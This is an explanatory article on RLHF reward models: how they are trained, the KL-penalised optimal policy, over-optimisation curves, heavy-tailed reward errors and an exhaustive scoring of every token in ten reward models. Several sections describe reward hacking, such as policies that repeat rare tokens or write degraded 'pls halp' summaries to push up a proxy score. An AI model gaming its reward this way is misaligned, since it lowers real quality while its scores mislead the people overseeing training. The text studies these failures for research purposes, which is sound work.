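# What the highest- and lowest-scoring responses reveal about reward models

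## Reward models and their extreme inputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, so that the score predicts human preference, and then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a chatbot. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

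Users never interact directly with the reward model, and developers have mostly treated it as an intermediate product. One way to examine it is to search for the responses it scores highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this exhaustively for single-token responses in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scoring every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models. How much such a search can reveal depends on where the scores come from and how RLHF uses them.

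### Tokens and scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or pieces of computer code. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000. Besides English words and fragments, these vocabularies include pieces of other languages and scripts, emoji, stretches of blank space and control tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. A common word can have several entries, because "love", "Love" and "love" with a space before it are different tokens. To write, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A Llama 3 model can therefore give only about 128,000 different one-token responses, but about 16 billion two-token responses.

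Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. They keep almost the whole network, so nearly everything in the reward model exists before training on human preferences begins. They replace the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token, with a linear layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt and response together, and at the last token it produces a long list of numbers that represents the whole text. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, as the base model and got better results from one pass through the preference data than from longer training.

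The preference data come from people who read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The usual reason for this method, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and their comparisons are more reliable. The comparisons are still noisy. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), annotators disagree so often in some older preference datasets that no model can predict more than 60 to 70 percent of the choices.

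To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It says that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 3.0 gives 0.95.

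Training uses the formula to fit the scores to people's choices. For each pair in the data, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the choice the person made. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability. With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with larger adjustments when the prediction was further off. Over many thousands of pairs, this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between scores.

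This procedure uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 produce the same predicted preference, 0.73, and the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.0. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that predicted preferences stay the same if one adds to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

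Comparing raw scores from two models makes even less sense. When Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the same question in 2025, the average score over the tokens that the vocabularies share ranged from about −30 in one model to about +17 in another. The variance ranged from about 12 to below 0.001. For this reason, researchers usually rank the responses by score within each model and compare the rankings. A ranking shows which response scored higher but doesn't show by how much, and the size of the gap matters a good deal during RLHF.

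### Training against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each round of RLHF, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Without a constraint, this process would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalize the policy for moving away from it. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single response, the penalty is a fixed weight times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the response is under the policy than under the starting model. If the response is ten times as likely and the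 weight is 1, the penalty lowers the score by 2.3 points. Lambert reports that most implementations of RLHF still used this penalty in 2026.

Score and penalty together have an exact best solution. Write q(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y to some prompt, p(y) for the policy's probability, and 1/β for the weight of the penalty. RLHF tries to maximise

average of r(y) − (1/β) × average of log(p(y) / q(y)),

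with both averages taken over the responses that the policy writes. The policy that does so is

p(y) = q(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Multiply the objective by β and rearrange it, and it becomes log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective peaks when the policy equals that distribution. (Rafailov and colleagues, like Lambert, use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so that in their version the reward is divided by β. The form here follows Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.)

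*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007. The literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the reward as exponentially tilting the starting model's habits, which still remain. If the same amount is added to every score for a prompt, it cancels out through Z, so here too only differences between scores matter.

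An invented example shows how the tilt affects a response with an extreme score. The starting model has three possible responses to a question: a good answer, with probability 0.6 and a reward model score of 2; a fair answer, with probability 0.399 and a score of 1; and a garbled string, with probability 0.001 and a score of 5.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Good answer | Fair answer | Garbled string |
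|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 (β = 1) | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 1/2 (β = 2) | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| 1/3 (β = 3) | 7% | 0.2% | 93% |

Under a strong penalty, the policy mostly moves from the fair answer to the good one, as its developers would want. As the penalty weakens and β rises, the garbled string overtakes the good answer. This happens once β times the string's 3-point lead in score exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between the two responses' starting probabilities, at a β of about 2.1. If the starting model had produced the string once in a billion tries, β would have had to reach about 6.7. A low starting probability can therefore offset a high score, but a list of top-scoring responses contains only the scores.

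Real training also falls short of the result the formula gives. The algorithms learn from responses the policy has generated, so the reward model's score for a string can't affect training if the policy never generates that string. Christian and colleagues said in 2025 that they did not know how the patterns in their rankings would interact with the starting model and the KL penalty during RLHF.

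The order among the lowest-scoring responses hardly affects the policy, because the exponentials of very low scores are all close to zero. It still matters which responses score that low, because RLHF will tend to remove a harmless word from the policy's answers if it scores far below its alternatives.

### What benchmarks leave out

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. RewardBench, the first public benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one of which its makers verified as better. The reward model scores each response separately. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent. The pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and in many of them the worse response has a small but checkable fault, such as a bug in a computer program. A public leaderboard ranks the models by their results.

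Accuracy on pairs predicts the outcome of RLHF poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. They then compared scores on this test with results in two uses of reward models. In the milder use, a fixed language model writes 16 responses and the reward model selects the best. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. In the other use, RLHF, they trained policies against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave weak policies, but those with scores from about 50 to 68 gave policies of similar quality, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different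 base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

Part of the explanation may be that the procedures involve different responses. A benchmark pair holds two ordinary responses, both written by a person or a competent language model. Selecting from 16 samples yields similar responses. RLHF keeps pushing the policy towards higher scores for as long as it runs, and Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty is there partly to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. A reward model could rank every pair in a benchmark correctly and still give its highest score to something that no benchmark contains. Researchers are therefore interested in extreme scores, especially the highest ones. Christian and colleagues argued in 2026 that a reward model's highest-scoring tokens are the ones that a policy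 trained against it will reflect most.

### Two readings of an extreme

The highest-scoring response of all may show what a reward model values. On this view, thousands of human choices have trained the model to give higher scores to a certain kind of content, and the top response contains only that content. Christian and colleagues leaned toward this view in 2025, when they called reward models the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems.

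An extreme score may instead show only where the reward model fails. The model learned from people's choices between whole answers, which put little constraint on the score of a lone word fragment or a row of brackets, but it scores these inputs anyway. Searching a whole vocabulary for the highest score also favors tokens whose scores are too high by error. If the scores of 128,000 tokens were only normally distributed noise, the top one would still be more than four standard deviations above the average and look like a strong preference.

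Scores for very short responses may be unreliable. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 essay from Interconnects, gives the scores of a publicly available reward model for a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" received −0.4 and "I love to walk the dog" received 2.3. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.2, and two words later, with the sentence still unfinished, it reached 2.4. According to the essay, practitioners commonly give little weight to cut-off responses during RLHF because their scores vary so wildly. A single token is often a cut-off response, although it is more natural to score one when the prompt asks for a one-word answer.

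If the highest- and lowest-scoring responses reflect values, the top responses should make sense as answers, stay at the top when the question is reworded, and swap places with the bottom ones when the question asks for the worst thing instead of the best. Similar preferences should also appear in longer responses and in the policies that RLHF produces. If the extremes are failures, the top responses should be meaningless text, in an order that shifts with trivial changes to the prompt. A single model can show both patterns, with sensible words at one end of its ranking and fragments of code at the other.

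A reward model's failure is not harmless in RLHF, because the formula for the best policy includes the score but not how it came about. Lambert mentions policies that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training had given those tokens high scores. This is a form of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

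## Maximising a learned reward, 2015 to 2024

Long before anyone looked for the inputs that a reward model scores highest, researchers were doing the same with neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes an image and returns a confidence for each of its categories, such as "lion". A program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect one of these confidences, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used this method, called gradient ascent, and also evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images and keep the ones that score best. The resulting images were unrecognisable to people, but leading networks assigned them to categories with 99.99 percent confidence, including an image of white noise that one network classified as a lion.

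Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) used gradient ascent to find images that strongly activated individual parts of GoogLeNet, a vision network. Many of the results were easy to interpret. Early layers responded to edges, and later ones to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The same kind of search had now found both learned features and meaningless images that networks scored highly, and a high score alone didn't show which a researcher had found.

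### Summaries that got worse as the score rose

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the same problem with text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used RLHF with a KL penalty to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and hired labellers to compare the summaries. The training worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

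To test how far they could push the method, the team then trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

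The paper prints samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model. The final policies had divergences of 14 and 18. At 18, a typical summary is already tens of millions of times more likely under the policy than under the starting model.

The over-optimised summaries share odd phrases. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summary after summary describes someone as acting "stubbornly" and the matter as "negatively effecting" something, then ends with a plea for help, often "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

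Some of these habits match biases that the team measured in ordinary text. Their reward models favoured longer summaries more than people did. The team also took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two times in three, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about one time in four. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the question was probably a sign of a faithful summary in much of the training data. The over-optimised policy, trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, ended nearly every summary with a request of this kind, which seems to exaggerate a preference that the reward model had learned.

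### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Human labels cost too much for anyone to trace this decline in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score along the way.

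They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The KL divergence then depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 responses and about 10 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score was

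best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimisation improves the responses, and b how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Past that point, either method leaves the responses worse than they were before optimisation, though the proxy score keeps climbing throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

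Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

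If the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise unrelated to quality, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, the noise can slow the improvement in gold score but can't reverse it. Picking the responses with the highest proxy scores partly means picking responses with high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

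One weakness of this setup is that the gold standard is another reward model. It may share errors with the proxies, and it can't show where the labels depart from what people want.

The KL penalty made the policy settle earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it helped no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their training settings, and later results have been more favourable. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the penalty worked decently, though less well than gradient regularization.

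The rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preference data without training a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with a reward based on a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. But the decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

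One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

Collecting more comparisons at the outset also has limited value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the possible gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their measurements closely fitted the predicted effect of data. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The KL divergence at which the gain stops growing increases with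 the logarithm itself, so it nearly doubles over the same range.

### When training reaches an extreme

These curves are averages over many responses. Whether RLHF will bring out one particular high-scoring response depends on the formula for the optimal policy, which weighs the response's score against its starting probability. The formula is easiest to apply as a ratio between two responses, as in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators:

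new odds = starting odds × e^(β × difference in score)

Here β is again the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer. The starting model is 100 million times as likely to produce a normal answer as a certain junk token, but the reward model scores the junk token 10 points higher.

With β = 1, the odds in favour of the junk token rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, to about 1 to 4,500, so the policy still almost always gives the normal answer. With β = 3, the odds rise by a factor of e^30, or about 10 trillion, to about 100,000 to 1, and the policy almost never gives the normal answer. The two responses are equally likely when β is about 1.84.

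The ranking is the same in both cases. In actual training, the policy would also first have to produce the token by chance. At the starting odds, a run that sampled a million answers to this prompt would have about a 1 percent chance of producing it at least once.

### Light and heavy tails

A 10-point lead wasn't enough at β = 1, but an even rarer response might lead by 20 points, or by 200. What matters is whether scores climb faster than the responses become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this question mathematically. They treat the reward as the sum of two parts, the true utility of a response and an error:

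reward = utility + error

The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare among the starting model's responses. If the probability of an error above x shrinks at least as fast as e^(−tx) for some positive number t, the tail is light, as in the normal distribution. If it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential, the tail is heavy, as in financial returns. The exponential matters because the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds by e^(β × score). With a heavy tail, this factor eventually grows faster than the probability of the responses shrinks, however strong the penalty.

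An invented example shows what this does to the KL penalty. Imagine a policy that behaves like its starting model except that, once in a while, it gives a response from far out in the tail. It can raise its average reward by at least 10 points with responses that score above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases, or with responses that score above a million in one case out of 100,000. The KL divergence that this requires is as follows:

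| Probability of a score above x under the starting model | Above 1,000, in 1% of cases | Above 1 million, in 0.001% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−x) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy needs about the same KL divergence from the starting model either way, but with the heavy tail, the divergence needed falls towards zero as the responses get more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies can be no more useful than the starting model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

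With light tails, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in reward. The paper also proves that if utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the optimal policy's utility to any level. Intuitively, a very high reward most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary response when the error has a heavy tail, but it usually means that utility is high as well when the tail is light enough.

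These results describe which policies exist or are optimal, but training may not find those policies. Kwa and colleagues produced the failure once, under artificial conditions. They trained a small language model on a reward with a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later, "the" dominated the responses, and the reward passed a billion. They note that capping the rewards, a common precaution, would have prevented this.

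Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept the original signs, which made the tails heavier without changing how the responses ranked. With a KL penalty, the policy's quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose at first and then collapsed. Quality held up much better with a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which penalises the policy more for making any one response vastly more likely. Two reward models can therefore rank all responses identically and still produce very different policies.

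### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on the Pythia language model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench. The researchers could observe only the total reward, not the error within it, but a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error.

The researchers first had each reward model score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chatbot. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to a normal distribution, and so were Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because a single outlier could have been the start of a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to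 the results for the chatbot's text, since a policy in RLHF starts from a model of that kind.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme responses, so the researchers also searched for them with a method that uses the reward model's gradients to find tokens that raise the score. They ran it for 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens. The best sequence scored 2.24, about 2.6 points above the average for the chatbot's own text. The chatbot's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340).

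A policy that gave this response 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. For the same divergence, a policy could give only the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of the chatbot's ordinary responses, which would raise the average reward far more. By the optimal-policy formula, β would have to be above 500 before this response became more likely than all the others combined.

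Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light tails, which is a much weaker claim than that they are safe to optimise. A sample of 30,000 gives little information about responses that occur once in a billion. The gradient search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so a better search might have found higher scores. The tests also covered only two models, although in 2026 Zhang and colleagues described widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

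The encouraging theorem also requires the error to be independent of utility. This is a larger problem than measuring the tails, because Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate the condition. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but varies only among mediocre responses. The highest rewards then all go to mediocre responses with large errors, so strong optimisation achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues also prefer this sort of dependence as an explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since the decline could not occur if the error were both light-tailed and independent. The summaries that ended in "pls halp" fit this explanation, because the features that raised their scores also made them worse.

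Finally, a light tail describes how quickly high scores become rare, not which responses receive them. In the junk token example, only one response had an extreme score, and that score was finite, yet the policy mostly produced that response once the penalty was weak enough. A program can't search all sequences of 133 tokens for such responses, but it can score every single-token response.

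## Scoring every token in ten reward models

In 2025, Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every possible single-token response. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with certainty, whereas a gradient search can miss them. They call the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal, and they later named the method exhaustive token search. The programmer Bruce Dawson used the same reasoning in a 2014 blog post, where he pointed out that standard 32-bit numbers have only about four billion values, so a mathematical function can be checked on all of them. A vocabulary has far fewer tokens than that, so a program can score every one.

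### The procedure

Christian and colleagues chose the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" because it invites a short reply and clearly separates good answers from bad ones. They gave each reward model this question as a user's message, with a single token as the chatbot's entire reply, and recorded the score. They repeated this for every token in the vocabulary, then sorted the tokens by score.

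Scoring each token takes a separate pass through the network. For one question, scoring every token with the study's four Gemma-based and six Llama-based models takes about 1.8 million passes. Scoring every two-token response with just one of the Llama-based models would take about 9,000 times as many.

The search covers every token, but it misses words that the vocabulary splits into more than one token. The Gemma and Llama vocabularies differ, so comparisons between the two families have to use the roughly 85,500 tokens they share.

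Christian and colleagues chose nine models from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard as of 14 January 2025, and added the best model with 2 billion parameters, which ranked 31st. In the table, models whose names begin with the same word or abbreviation come from the same developer.

| Reward model | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Leaderboard rank | Skewness of scores | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
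| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | 2 | 0.44 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27 | 3 | 0.07 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | 5 | 0.88 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 10 | 1.12 | LIFE |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 11 | 1.13 | LOVE |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 12 | 1.76 | Love |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8 | 17 | 0.50 | LOVE |
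| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3 | 19 | 1.67 | freedom |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8 | 20 | 1.06 | LOVE |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2 | 31 | 1.46 | LOVE |

None of the ten comes from the developer of a leading commercial chatbot, and the reward models that those companies use may behave differently.

### Two models from one developer

Christian and colleagues devote the most discussion to comparing GRM-Gemma2-2B with GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The models are close in size, and the same developer trained both on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. These are their ten highest-scoring tokens and their lowest. Entries that look identical differ only in whether a space precedes the word.

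| Place | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LOVE | 4.594 | freedom | 3.359 |
| 2 | LOVE | 4.562 | Freedom | 3.266 |
| 3 | felicity | 4.469 | Freedom | 3.266 |
| 4 | love | 4.344 | LOVE | 3.250 |
| 5 | love | 4.312 | LIFE | 3.203 |
| 6 | Love | 4.281 | .life | 3.000 |
| 7 | Love | 4.281 | CONNECTION | 2.969 |
| 8 | sonder | 4.219 | imagination | 2.844 |
| 9 | sonder | 4.219 | Love | 2.672 |
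| 10 | Wonder | 4.188 | Love | 2.672 |
| Last | a term for sexual violence | −9.625 | .assertFalse | −11.438 |

The top 22 tokens of the Gemma-based model contain only nine different words: love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss, joy, miraculous and miracle. Nearly all of them name a feeling or something that causes one. The Llama-based model's top 22 also include love, along with opportunity, discovery, experience, unity and loyalty. Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based model's list as more individualistic and active, and the Gemma-based model's as more interdependent and emotional. They later traced this contrast to the base models.

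Grammar seems to matter little. "Miraculous" scores slightly above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question. The Llama-based model's sixth-ranked token is ".life", a code fragment that happens to contain a suitable word.

The high score for "sonder" is stranger. The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The same letters begin the common German word "sondern" ("but rather"), which is probably why Gemma's vocabulary has tokens for them. The score alone can't show whether Koenig's word or the German one raised it.

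The two lists differ even more at the bottom. The Gemma-based model's 22 lowest tokens are mostly words for violent crimes and the people who commit them, along with slurs, profanities and Hitler's name. They also include "ransomware" and, for no obvious reason, "pathologist". Among the 22 lowest tokens of the Llama-based model, 18 are pieces of code or rows of symbols, such as ".startswith" and long lines of asterisks. Both lists also contain neutral words for minority groups.

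Christian and colleagues suggest that the violent words and slurs reflect training for harmlessness, and the code fragments training for helpfulness. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in 2026 that both models learned from the same preference data, since data that rewarded harmlessness in one model would have done so in the other. The models may have learned the same lessons from the data but still differ in how they score responses unlike anything in it, which would make the base model a likelier source of the difference. In either case, the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens reveal little about its values, because a piece of code is a bad answer to the question but not a worse thing than murder.

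### What a gap in score means

The developer of these two models trained them with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a gap between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference. In the Gemma-based model, the higher of the two "LOVE" tokens leads "miracle" by 4.594 − 3.859 = 0.735 points:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.735)) = 0.68

The model thus predicts that a person would choose "LOVE" over "miracle" 68 percent of the time, or 67 percent for the other "LOVE" token. "Miracle" ranks 22nd, with about a quarter of a million tokens below it. The highest and lowest tokens are 14.2 points apart, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 million to one that a person would choose the highest. These figures need some caution because they extrapolate to single words from comparisons between whole answers.

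In the Llama-based model, "freedom" leads "LOVE" by only 0.109 points, a predicted preference of 53 percent. "LOVE" leads "love" by 0.969 points, or 72 percent. Capitalization therefore affects the score more than the choice between freedom and love, the contrast for which the pair is best known. In eight of the ten models, the top token is a word in capitals. Capitalization looks like a spurious feature, a property that changes the score without making the response better. Capitals don't always raise the score, since "freedom" scores above "Freedom".

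The scores also come in steps. All the Gemma-based model's published scores between 4 and 8 are multiples of 1/32, and those below −8 are multiples of 1/16, which matches the precision of a common 16-bit number format. The scores of its two "LOVE" tokens differ by one step. Its 22 lowest tokens share only seven scores, so their exact order means very little.

By the optimal-policy formula with β = 1, RLHF would change the odds between "LOVE" and "miracle" by a factor of about 2.1, because their scores differ by 0.735 points. The average token among those shared with Llama scores −5.279, and the odds of "LOVE" relative to such a token would rise by a factor of about 19,000. With this penalty, RLHF would strongly favour the top-scoring words over the rest of the vocabulary, but which of them the policy used would depend largely on the starting model's probabilities, so "sonder" would stay rare.

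This arithmetic doesn't apply to all ten models. ArmoRM, for example, scores several dimensions of preference separately, and the variance of its final scores is below 0.001. If these were Bradley–Terry scores, one typical token would beat another about half the time. In the older of the two 27-billion-parameter Skywork models, whose scores have a variance of 12, a token one standard deviation above another would win 97 percent of the time.

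### How far the ten models agree

Eight of the ten models give their highest score to some form of "love". These include four of the six models based on Llama, so GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which ranks "freedom" first, is not typical of Llama-based reward models. The full lists in Christian and colleagues' appendix show how much the rankings vary below first place.

GRM-Llama3-8B comes from the same developer as the pair above. Its second-highest token is a control token that marks the end of a text, which as a reply is no answer. "Subjective" is third, and programming terms such as "InterruptedException" also appear in its top twenty, but its lowest tokens are words for violence, as in the Gemma-based model. In the Llama-based Skywork model, "disputed" is third and "opinion" fourth, with "debated", "Depends" and "Unsure" further down the top twenty. These words comment on the question instead of answering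 it. The Gemma-based Skywork models have words like "love", "joy", "happiness" and "peace" near the top, and none that comment on the question.

The lowest-scoring tokens are more mixed. Most lists include slurs and words for sexual violence. QRM-Gemma-2-27B also has "airlines" and "semesters" among its lowest twenty, and ArmoRM has both "Democrats" and "Republicans". QRM-Llama3.1-8B gives some of its lowest scores to the Persian words for "September", "skin" and "commercial". A Persian word is a poor reply to an English question, whatever it means. In several models, a very low score can mean that a token is offensive, in the wrong language or not a word, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these.

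The shape of the distributions is more consistent. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation, cubes the result and averages the cubes. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the tail above the mean is longer. Over the shared tokens, it was positive in all ten models, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher.

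In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the top token is about seven standard deviations above the mean of the shared tokens, and the bottom token is about three below it. Normally distributed noise would put both about four and a half standard deviations from the mean. Noise could also be lopsided, but it would be very unlikely to fill the top 22 places with nine words of similar meaning. So at least the top of the ranking reflects something the network has learned about the words.

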